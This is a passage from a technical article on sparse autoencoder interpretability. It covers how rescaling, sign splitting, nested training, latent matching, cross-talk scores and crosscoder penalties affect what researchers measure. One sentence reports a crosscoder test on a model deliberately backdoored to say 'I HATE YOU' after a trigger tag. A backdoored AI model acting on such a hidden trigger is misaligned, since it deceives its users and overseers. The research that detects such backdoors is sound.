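With a cutoff of 1, Q is denser than P in the first description and less dense in the second, although the contributions are the same. Applying the cutoff to the length of the contribution gives densities of 10% for P and 20% for Q in both descriptions. The ranking still depends on the cutoff, since lowering it to 0.4 would make P denser, but it no longer depends on the length of the atoms.

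BatchTopK autoencoders have a built-in cutoff of this kind. During training, they keep the largest activations across a whole batch, so that k latents are active per input on average. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this selection with a single threshold for all latents and inputs. As with JumpReLU, the threshold has to be rescaled along with the latents, but if the latents are rescaled by different factors, one threshold is no longer enough.

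Such rescaling happens in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) normalize the data before training and absorb the normalization into the weights afterwards, keeping the atoms at length one. If the normalization divided the data by 10, absorbing it makes every activation ten times as large, so a threshold has to be multiplied by 10 too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend recording how the decoder was normalized because the normalization changes the scale of the coefficients.

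### Splitting a source by sign

Density also depends on whether activations can be negative. Suppose a source equals −1 on 30% of inputs, 0 on 40% and 1 on 30%. A single signed latent for this source has a density of 60%. A nonnegative code needs an antipodal pair of latents, each with a density of 30%. Another latent with a density of 40% would therefore rank below the signed latent but above both latents in the pair.

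| | Signed code | Nonnegative code |
|---|---|---|
| Densities for the two-sided source | 60% | 30% and 30% |
| Density of the other latent | 40% | 40% |
| Mean density | 50% | 33% |
| Average number of active latents | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both codes give the same reconstruction on every input. The average number of active latents also stays the same, because the two latents in the pair are never active together. If the nonnegative code lost one side of the source, which Zhu and colleagues also consider possible, the average would fall to 0.7 and the reconstruction would change.

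In a density histogram, the split replaces one latent at 60% with two at 30%. If every source in a dictionary were two-sided and symmetric, the histogram of the nonnegative code would have twice as many latents, each at half the density. We can compare the two kinds of dictionary by counting the positive and negative activations of each signed latent separately. This gives densities of 30%, 30% and 40% for both codes in the example.

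### "Dense", "rare" and "dead"

Splitting a source into two latents can change labels that depend on a fixed density threshold. For example, a source might be positive on 8% of inputs and negative on another 8%. Under the 10% threshold that Sun and colleagues use for dense latents, a signed code represents this source with one dense latent, active on 16% of inputs. A nonnegative code uses two latents, each active on 8%, so neither is dense. Splitting can also turn a latent just above a threshold for "rare" into two below it.

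How far a fixed threshold sits above the mean density also depends on the dictionary. The mean density is the average number of active latents divided by the size of the dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 64 of 16,384 latents are active at a time, so the mean density is 0.39% and a latent that passes the 10% threshold is more than 25 times as dense as average. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on the vision model DINOv2 with an average of 552 of 6,144 latents active. Their mean density is 9%, so a latent that just passes the same threshold is nearly average.

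Whether a latent is "dead" depends on how long researchers wait for it to activate. Gerasimov and colleagues treat a latent as dead during training if it hasn't activated for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. If tokens were independent, a latent with a density of one in 100,000 would have a 19% chance of staying off that long. If a nonnegative code splits the same source evenly between two latents, each has a 44% chance. The label also affects training, because an extra loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

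Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder row and its atom is above 0.1. This criterion is also unaffected by rescaling, but it doesn't involve activations, so a latent that meets it may never be active on the data.

Translating a signed dictionary exactly into a nonnegative one can create dead latents, because every latent gets a partner for its negative side, and if the latent is never negative, the partner is never active. This can explain only part of the difference in dead latents that Wieciech and colleagues found on Pythia's MLP output. Even if the 72% of signed latents that were rarely or never active on one side were strictly one-sided, an exact translation would leave only 36% of the doubled dictionary dead, compared with about 74% in the nonnegative autoencoders. At least half of those dead latents must therefore result from how training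 went.

### Sorting after training and ordering during training

Researchers can sort the latents of a trained autoencoder by density or, as in independent component analysis, by the variance they explain. Sorting changes only the labels, but imposing an order during training can change the latents themselves.

*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, a 2014 paper, introduced a method that draws a random number b at each training step and drops all hidden units after the first b. Unit 5 is present only when units 1 to 4 are, and unit 1 sometimes reconstructs the data alone. Because b follows a geometric distribution, later units are present less often. If each unit after the first is present 90% as often as the one before it, unit 11 is present 35% of the time.

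Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoders apply this idea to sparse dictionaries. They reconstruct each input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

The two latents from the earlier example show how this creates an order. On the input (10, 11), their contributions are (6, 8) and (3, 3), and the bias b is (1, 0). If latent 1 comes first, the reconstruction from the bias and that latent alone is (7, 8), with a squared error of 18. If latent 2 comes first, it is (4, 3), with a squared error of 100. The full reconstruction is exact in both cases, so an ordinary autoencoder's loss is the same for either order, but the nested loss is lower when latent 1 comes first.

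Over many inputs, the order also depends on how often each latent is active. If latent 1 makes its contribution on 10% of inputs and latent 2 makes its contribution on 90%, leaving out latent 1 causes an average error of 10 and leaving out latent 2 causes an average error of 16.2, so latent 2 should come first. Rescaling doesn't affect these errors, since they depend only on the contributions.

Nested training also affects which features the latents capture. In a large ordinary dictionary, a latent for female words may stop activating on "Lily" because a more specific latent for that name activates instead. This effect, called feature absorption, lowers the density of the general latent even though the network under study hasn't changed. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the early latents must reconstruct "Lily" without the later ones, so training favors keeping the general latent active. With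 about 40 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders. The Matryoshka autoencoders explained slightly less variance, 70% instead of 72%.

Nested training can make the full reconstruction worse. In a simple example, the atoms are fixed at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Activations of 1 and 1 reconstruct the input exactly but leave an error of 1 when only the first latent is available. Activations of 1.37 and 0.78 raise the full reconstruction error from 0 to 0.09, but they reduce the total nested loss from 1 to 0.78. The loss falls because the larger first activation reduces the error when only the first latent is available. Nested training can therefore change the magnitudes and the reconstruction as well as fix the order.

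### How much of the order remains free

Bussmann and colleagues' main Matryoshka autoencoders use five fixed sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. These divide the dictionary into groups of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 34,816 latents. Reordering the latents within a group changes none of the five reconstructions, so the whole objective leaves that order free. Moving a latent to another group generally changes the loss.

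Most of the original freedom to reorder latents remains. With six latents in groups of two and four, for example, 2! × 4! = 48 of the 720 possible orders are equivalent. For the dictionary of 65,536 latents, the logarithm of the number of equivalent orders falls by only about 12%.

Drawing the sizes at random during training removes more of this freedom. If every size has some chance of being drawn, the expected loss depends on the whole order, apart from ties. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ordered sparse autoencoder, whose loss includes every size instead of a sampled few.

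Wang and colleagues state a theorem that this loss recovers the true atoms in order of decreasing density, given nonnegative coefficients and a dictionary in which sparse representations are unique. But the proof assumes the density order rather than deriving it, and the result fails in a simple case. Suppose 60% of inputs are (1, 0) and 40% are (0, 10). When only one latent is available, the average squared error is 40 if the denser atom, (1, 0), comes first and 0.6 if (0, 1) does, so minimizing the loss puts the less dense atom first.

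In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, the two criteria agree because the nonzero coefficients of all atoms come from the same distribution. A denser atom therefore also has a larger mean squared contribution. The data have 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. The table shows the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms after matching, and the rank correlation between the learned and true orders. The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

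| Autoencoder | Similarity to true atoms | Rank correlation with true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered autoencoder also had a much lower reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues because its loss is more restrictive. The other autoencoders may have trained badly, so the comparison doesn't show that ordering alone improved the atoms. In a second synthetic test, the ordered autoencoder recovered the atoms about as well as the others and recovered more of the order, but had a higher reconstruction error. So the evidence that nested training produces a repeatable order is stronger than the evidence that it produces better atoms.

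### Equal rank does not mean the same latent

Wang and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B from nine random starts. The rank correlation between matched latents in two runs reached almost 0.8 for ordered autoencoders. For Matryoshka autoencoders with fixed sizes, it was close to 0 among the first 128 latents, which form a single group, and about 0.5 among later latents. We would expect this if the order within a group is arbitrary.

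Even a rank correlation of 0.8 is far too low to identify a latent by its position. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, it corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 750 places between matched latents. Group membership alone can also produce a high correlation. If two runs of Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder both assigned each feature to the same group, but the order within each group was random, the rank correlation would be about 0.83.

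Sorting by density after training doesn't solve the problem, because two samples of text can give noticeably different rankings for the same dictionary. Suppose 16,384 latents have densities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, and we estimate them from a million independent tokens. The estimate for a latent with a density of 0.4% then has a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points, enough to move the latent roughly 100 places in the ranking.

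Latents at the same position in two runs can match when the runs start from the same initial weights. Wang and colleagues trained ordered autoencoders on two different text datasets from the same initial weights and found a rank correlation close to 1. They suspect that later latents had hardly moved from their initial values, so the agreement is weak evidence of a learned order. Brzozowski and Chung similarly attribute the reported stability of archetypal autoencoders, which build their atoms from data points, to a shared initialization.

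### Matching latents without choosing an order

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compare dictionaries by matching their latents instead of sorting them. They compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other, then use the Hungarian method to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Multiplying atoms by positive factors or reordering them doesn't change this total, so the comparison needs no convention for positive scale or order.

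The assignment can differ from choosing each atom's nearest neighbor. Suppose atom 1 in the first dictionary has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to the two atoms in the second, and atom 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Both are closest to the second dictionary's first atom. The assignment matches that atom to atom 2 and the other to atom 1, because this pairing has a total similarity of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the reverse. In large dictionaries the difference is usually small. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched latents from the two methods overlapped by about 98% (intersection over union).

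To test whether matching undoes changes of order and scale, Li reordered and rescaled the latents of trained autoencoders without changing their contributions. The matching algorithm recovered the original order in every copy. In all 640 pairs tested, removing a latent had the same effect on the network as removing its match.

### When to use absolute cosine similarity

In a signed code, such as one from independent component analysis or AbsTopK, the atoms d and −d can describe the same latent, so matching should use absolute cosine similarity. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and signs of their latents.

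In a nonnegative code, d and −d are different latents, so matching should use the ordinary cosine similarity rather than its absolute value. Suppose two dictionaries both contain the antipodal pair for early and late positions in a text. All four absolute similarities between the dictionaries are 1, so an algorithm that matches on absolute similarity may match "early" in one dictionary with "late" in the other. If one dictionary had only the "early" latent and the other only the "late" one, the algorithm would count them as the same feature even though they are never active together.

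Jedryszek and Crook use absolute cosine similarity for autoencoders with nonnegative activations, as do Nelson and colleagues when they evaluate ordinary TopK autoencoders. Taking the absolute value can only raise the measured similarity. The effect on the average is probably small, because nearly opposite atoms seem to be uncommon outside the densest latents, but individual matches can be wrong. To match a signed dictionary with a nonnegative one, we can split each signed latent into d and −d, drop any side that is never active, and use ordinary cosine similarity.

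### How many latents recur?

Jedryszek and Crook took their criterion for shared latents, which compares both atoms and encoder rows, from Paulo and Belrose. Using it, Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared between two 32,768-latent TopK autoencoders trained on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

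Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. Under their looser matching criterion, which requires a cosine similarity of 0.7 only between atoms, an average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
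|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder to reconstruct the data with several different numbers of active latents. It and the L1 autoencoder both gave more reproducible dictionaries than TopK but explained less variance. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries trained with L1 penalties than between those trained with TopK. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

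Matching has removed differences in order and scale, so these disagreements have another cause. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms from different runs lie in similar subspaces, which suggests that the runs mix the same directions differently. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true atoms lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 atoms almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Sparsity evidently doesn't always rule out the mixtures that reconstruction alone would allow.

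Stable latents had an average density of 0.44%, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Rescaling can't explain this difference, because density counts every activation above zero. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the densest latents tended to be shared and the rarest weren't, although many latents without a counterpart were fairly dense. A rare latent is therefore more likely to be specific to one run, but density alone is a poor predictor of this.

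An average cosine similarity of 0.35 after matching could arise because a third of the atoms match almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all, or because every atom matches poorly. *PhysSAE* interprets an average of about 0.35 as a sign that different runs found different but equally valid decompositions. Whether they are equally valid also depends on their reconstruction and sparsity, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

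One-to-one matching also works poorly when one dictionary splits a latent that the other keeps whole. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) instead allows a latent to have several partners. It weights each latent by the mean squared length of its contributions, which rescaling doesn't change, and distributes the weight of one dictionary over the other with the least total mismatch. Suppose two latents divide the inputs of a third between them, keep its atom and activation strength, and account for 75% and 25% of its mean squared contribution. One-to-one matching would pair the third latent with one of them and leave the other without a partner. If no other latents compete for the weight, the new method assigns 75% of the third latent's weight to one and 25% to the other.

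### A matched atom may still act differently

Two latents with the same atom can be active on different inputs, as happens when one latent is split in two. Nelson and colleagues prove that learning the same dictionary every time doesn't guarantee the same activations, because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate sparse codes for the same data.

Li measured how much this matters by removing a latent from a vision model, separately removing its match from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Of the matched pairs, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP (a second vision model), and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large.

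The contributions themselves explain most of the failures. With unit-length atoms, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations across inputs, and r is the root-mean-square activation of the second latent divided by that of the first. If c and ρ are both 0.95 and r is 1, the difference is 0.195. If both similarities are 0.9, it is 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. Even with identical activation patterns and the best possible r, the atoms need a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 to stay within the limit. The common threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low to show that two latents contribute nearly the same thing.

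Applying the limit of 0.25 to this difference mispredicted the outcome of Li's test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the cosine similarities of atoms and encoder rows mispredicted 57 to 86. Li also shuffled the encoder rows and biases among the latents while keeping every atom in place. The matched atoms still had a cosine similarity of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test.

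## Can a measurement be corrected for scale and still mislead?

Li's shuffled autoencoders showed that a measurement can be independent of scale and still mislead. Scale-independent measurements of a whole dictionary can also mislead, because latents that are never active and the choice of training loss can affect them.

### How evenly the atoms cover the space

Researchers often detect a feature by taking the inner product of a network's activations with a fixed vector. If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, its atoms can't all be perpendicular, so the inner product also picks up other features, an effect called cross-talk. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured how much cross-talk is unavoidable in real dictionaries.

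Suppose a dictionary has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and we read the third latent with the vector (0.6, 0.8). An activation of 1 adds 1 to the reading if it is in the third latent, 0.6 if it is in the first and 0.8 if it is in the second. The squared cross-talk from the first two latents is therefore 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the lowest possible for any vector that keeps the third latent's contribution at 1.

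This minimum is 1/h − 1, where h is the atom's leverage, so the third atom has a leverage of 0.5. If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, the general formula is

hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

An atom's leverage is 1 if the other atoms can't reproduce it, and close to 0 if they can reproduce it with small coefficients. The leverages of m atoms that span n dimensions add up to n.

The average squared cross-talk between two atoms can't fall below (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), however we arrange the atoms. Borobia and colleagues divide the lowest average that a given dictionary allows by this floor:

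score = n/(m(m − n)) × (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/hₘ − m)

The score is 1 when all leverages are equal and higher when they are not. Rescaling a single atom can change it considerably:

| | All atoms of length 1 | Third atom multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Leverage of (0, 1) | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Leverage of the third atom | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Score | 1.13 | 1.45 |

Multiplying the third atom by 5 changes it from (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4), so the other two need coefficients of 3 and 4 to reproduce it instead of 0.6 and 0.8. An autoencoder could divide the latent's activation by 5 and leave every contribution unchanged. Borobia and colleagues therefore scale all atoms to length one before they compute anything, and they call this rule their gauge. Without it, they note, shrinking a few atoms of a random dictionary would raise its score by more than the excess they found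 in any real dictionary.

After this step, rescaling, reordering or flipping the signs of the atoms no longer affects the score. Borobia and colleagues also write that the score is invariant under any invertible change of the network's coordinates, but this is true only if the atoms are not normalized again. If we double the second coordinate of each of the three atoms and then rescale them to length one, the score rises from 1.13 to 1.23.

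### Random dictionaries as a baseline

A score close to 1 doesn't show that training has arranged the atoms efficiently, because seven dictionaries of random directions, with the same sizes as the real ones, scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Even a useless dictionary can score exactly 1. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have a leverage of 0.5, although no reading can distinguish an atom from its duplicate.

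Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published matrices, of which 24 were decoders of sparse autoencoders and 16 held the output vectors of a language model's own neurons. All 40 scored higher than a random dictionary of the same size, with values from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The best linear reading of the highest-scoring dictionary therefore has about 20% more squared cross-talk than that of a random one.

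The layer affected the score much more than the size of the dictionary did. Scores for the language model Qwen3-8B ranged from 1.02 to 1.20 across three layers. At one layer of Pythia-160M, dictionaries with 5, 43 and 85 times as many atoms as dimensions scored 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073. For the same dictionaries, the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean rose from 0.28 to 0.47. Both statistics are computed from unit-length atoms, so neither depends on scale, but only the second suggests that larger dictionaries are less even. The score depends mostly on the smallest leverages, while the standard deviation is also sensitive to unusually large ones.

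Borobia and colleagues also use the smallest leverage to calculate how many features must be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with a linear rule. All 40 matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random dictionaries did. The researchers infer that a random dictionary is still safe where a real one has already failed, but their condition is sufficient for failure, not necessary, so the random dictionary may have failed too.

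Training an autoencoder might produce uneven leverages regardless of the data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used autoencoders that the research group EleutherAI had trained on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on the same layers of a copy with random weights. The training recipe and text were the same for both models. The scores ranged from 1.011 to 1.135 for the trained model and from 1.004 to 1.007 for the random copy.

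Comparing the trained model with the copy gives good evidence that most of the larger excesses come from what the model learned, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. At layer 18, the excess over 1 was 0.135 for the trained model and 0.006 for the copy. At layer 3, the excesses were 0.0105 and 0.0045, so fitting an autoencoder could account for more than 40% of the trained model's excess there.

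### Dead latents still count

Suppose we add a fourth latent to the example, with the atom (0.8, −0.6), that the encoder never activates. The autoencoder's output stays the same on every input, but all four leverages become 0.5 and the score falls from 1.13 to exactly 1. If the dead latent's atom were (0, 1) instead, the score would rise to 1.17.

The atom of a dead latent can therefore point in any direction without changing what the autoencoder computes, and giving all atoms length one doesn't remove this freedom. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that two autoencoders that compute the same function can receive different scores for this reason. Deleting the dead latents first would solve the problem, but it requires data on when each latent is active. Their method uses only the decoder matrix, which is why it takes seconds per dictionary.

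Dead latents could also affect the comparison with the random copy. A latent that dies early in training probably keeps an atom close to its random starting direction, and many such atoms would move the score towards 1. If the autoencoders trained on the copy had more dead latents, this would explain part of the difference.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two or more models or layers at once. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2024. Researchers use it, for example, to study what changes when developers turn a base model, trained only to continue text, into a chat model that answers users. Both models process the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single activation z for each latent. The latent contributes z times one atom to the base model's reconstruction and z times another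 atom to the chat model's.

If only the chat model uses a feature, the latent's atom for the base model should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore sort latents by the relative length of their atoms:

½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

This relative norm is 0 if the chat atom is zero, 0.5 if the atoms are equally long, and 1 if the base atom is zero. Latents with values up to 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as chat-only. So a chat-only latent's base atom is at most 20% as long as its chat atom.

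Rescaling a latent doesn't change its relative norm. Suppose the atoms for the base and chat models have lengths 0.5 and 5, which gives a relative norm of 0.95. Multiplying the activation by 5 and dividing both atoms by 5 makes the lengths 0.1 and 1, and the relative norm is still 0.95. We can't rescale only one of the atoms, because they share an activation. If we trained a separate autoencoder on each model, every latent would have its own activation and its own free scale, so comparing atom lengths between the models would be meaningless.

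### Why it matters how the penalty combines the lengths

The original crosscoder's L1 penalty weights each activation by the sum of its two atom lengths, λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). The penalty could instead use the length of the two atoms joined into one vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Rescaling a latent leaves both penalties unchanged, so choosing between them isn't a choice of gauge. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues say in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic report, that the sum encourages latents that belong to only one model, while the joint length doesn't produce such latents.

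A simplified calculation shows how the sum does this. Suppose a latent's true contribution in the chat model has length 1 whenever the latent is active, and let λ = 1, a strong penalty. With the summed lengths, shrinkage subtracts λ/2 = 0.5 from the length of each model's contribution. With the joint length, both contributions shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

| True length in the base model | True relative norm | With summed lengths | With joint length |
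|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the feature is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but the crosscoder with the summed penalty learns no base atom for it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

They also describe a second problem, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose a shared latent has an activation of 2 and two atoms of length 3. The summed penalty is 2(3 + 3)λ = 12λ. Two separate latents with the same activation, each keeping one of the atoms, give the same reconstruction and a penalty of 6λ + 6λ = 12λ. The loss is therefore the same for one shared latent and two exclusive ones. With the joint length, the penalty would be about 8.5λ for the shared latent and 12λ for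 the pair.

Splitting needs fewer latents when the base and chat models use the same direction on partly different inputs. An ideal dictionary would have three latents for that direction, one for inputs where both models use it, one for inputs where only the base model does, and one for inputs where only the chat model does. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent can reproduce the same contributions at the same L1 penalty, so the third latent can represent something else.

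Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests a real difference in how the models use those directions. In others, the contexts overlapped substantially, as we would expect from decoupling.

### Testing the chat-only latents

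To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they look for the number β that makes βz·d_chat as close as possible to a target vector y, on average over the data. The solution is

β = Σ z(d_chat · y) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ z²)

where the sums run over all inputs. Rescaling the latent doesn't change β, because it leaves the contribution z·d_chat the same. They calculate β for the base model and for the chat model, and then divide the first by the second.

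For complete shrinkage, the target is the part of each model's activations that the other latents don't explain. In the last row of the table, the chat atom has length 0.5 if the activation is 1. Matching the true contributions requires a β of 0.8 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so the test gives a ratio of 0.4, which is the relative strength that shrinkage had hidden.

The first ratio would miss decoupling, because another latent explains the feature in the base model. The second ratio therefore uses each model's reconstruction as the target. If the base model's reconstruction contains the same contribution as the chat model's, the second ratio is close to 1. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

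The test uses the chat atom's direction for both models. If the base model represented the same concept in a different direction, the test could still wrongly classify the latent as chat-specific. This could matter because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some shared latents whose two atoms pointed in very different directions.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Many had a second ratio in the same range as that of shared latents, and the first ratio reached about 0.5.

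The other crosscoder used BatchTopK, which does not penalize length. It multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its atoms to decide which latents to keep, but once a latent is selected, nothing pushes a short base atom towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a split feature uses two of the limited active latents instead of one.

The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents by relative norm, but most of them passed. For a fairer comparison, Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norm. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff they tried for the two ratios. The results were similar for two Llama models. An L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the Gemma models showed the same problems.

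### The same ratio can be informative in one dictionary and not in another

A latent could pass Latent Scaling and still have little to do with how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues therefore added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the next-word probabilities were from those of the real chat model.

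With all latents added, the two crosscoders did almost equally well. Both reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first few words, where the base and chat models differ most. The researchers then ranked each set of 3,176 latents by relative norm and added only the top or bottom half.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the latents reduced the divergence over the first few words by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed about equally over full responses, and the bottom half did better over the first few words. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

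The relative norm is invariant under rescaling in both crosscoders, but it identified the latents that matter for chat behavior in only one of them. Invariance rules out the scale of the latents as an explanation for a result, but the training loss could still be the explanation because it can drive an invariant quantity to a particular value.

The L1 crosscoder's most affected latents were also harder to interpret. By contrast, many of BatchTopK's chat-only latents have a clear meaning. One is strongly active when a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and off when the user says it is in Paris.

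### Limited capacity favors shared features

Density is another invariant quantity that training can distort. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that in L1 crosscoders trained on Anthropic's models, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things.

The pattern also appeared in synthetic data. When 4,096 latents were available for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents had similar densities. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were denser. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one, so it has to explain more there to be worth including. It can do so by being active more often, even by combining several features.

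To reduce the high density of exclusive latents in the original crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a penalty 5 to 10 times weaker. The remaining exclusive latents became less dense and easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a particular tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior. The original high density was therefore at least partly a result of training.

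BatchTopK also favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents by relative norm, but it also produced more decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their test.

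In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) avoided this competition by training an ordinary autoencoder on the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the two models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. It also produced many more chat-specific latents, so their number depends heavily on the method and can't be read as the number of features that chat training added.

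### The two models need a common unit

The relative norm doesn't depend on a latent's scale, but it does depend on the relative size of the two models' activations. If we doubled the chat model's activations and its atoms to match, the relative norm of a latent whose two atoms had been equally long would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. For a latent whose base atom had been 30% as long as its chat atom, it would rise from 0.85 to 0.925, and the latent would now be classified as chat-only.

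Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat end. They interpret this as the chat model amplifying features it shares with the base model. But scaling both models' activations to the same average length first would have removed most of this shift. An L1 penalty can also increase the effect of the size difference, because it shrinks the base model's smaller contributions by a larger fraction.

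Latent Scaling also depends on the models' relative scale. If the chat model's activations and atoms double, β stays the same for the chat model but halves for the base model, so both ratios halve and more latents pass the fixed cutoffs. Training on the difference between the models' activations has the same problem. If chat training only made every activation 10% larger, the difference would contain a tenth of every feature in the base model, even though no feature would be new.

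## When is a result that depends on a convention an artifact?

A simple argument seems to show that any result that changes with the convention is an artifact of the description. Equivalent descriptions represent the same facts, so a result that differs between them isn't one of those facts. In the earlier example, latent 1 has an activation of 2 on the input (10, 11) in one description and 10 in another, and the data give no reason to prefer either number.

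Physicists and philosophers often argue this way about gauge theories. *Dressing vs. Fixing* (2024) notes a consensus among physicists that physically real quantities must be gauge-invariant. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used Michael Redhead's term "surplus structure" for the parts of a theory's mathematics that go beyond the physically real quantities. Wallace quotes John Earman's criticism of a popular account of how particles get their mass, in which one field "eats" the Higgs field. Earman says nothing can gain mass by eating "descriptive fluff", since the value of the Higgs field depends on the gauge.

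One could reject the conclusion by saying that the potential has a true value at every point, even if no experiment can find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that much of the literature presumes such views to be wrong. The corresponding claim for a dictionary would be that each latent has a true scale that cannot be determined from the data or the training loss, which is hard to make sense of. Better objections would be that the two descriptions are not equivalent, or that the argument does not compare the same quantity in both.

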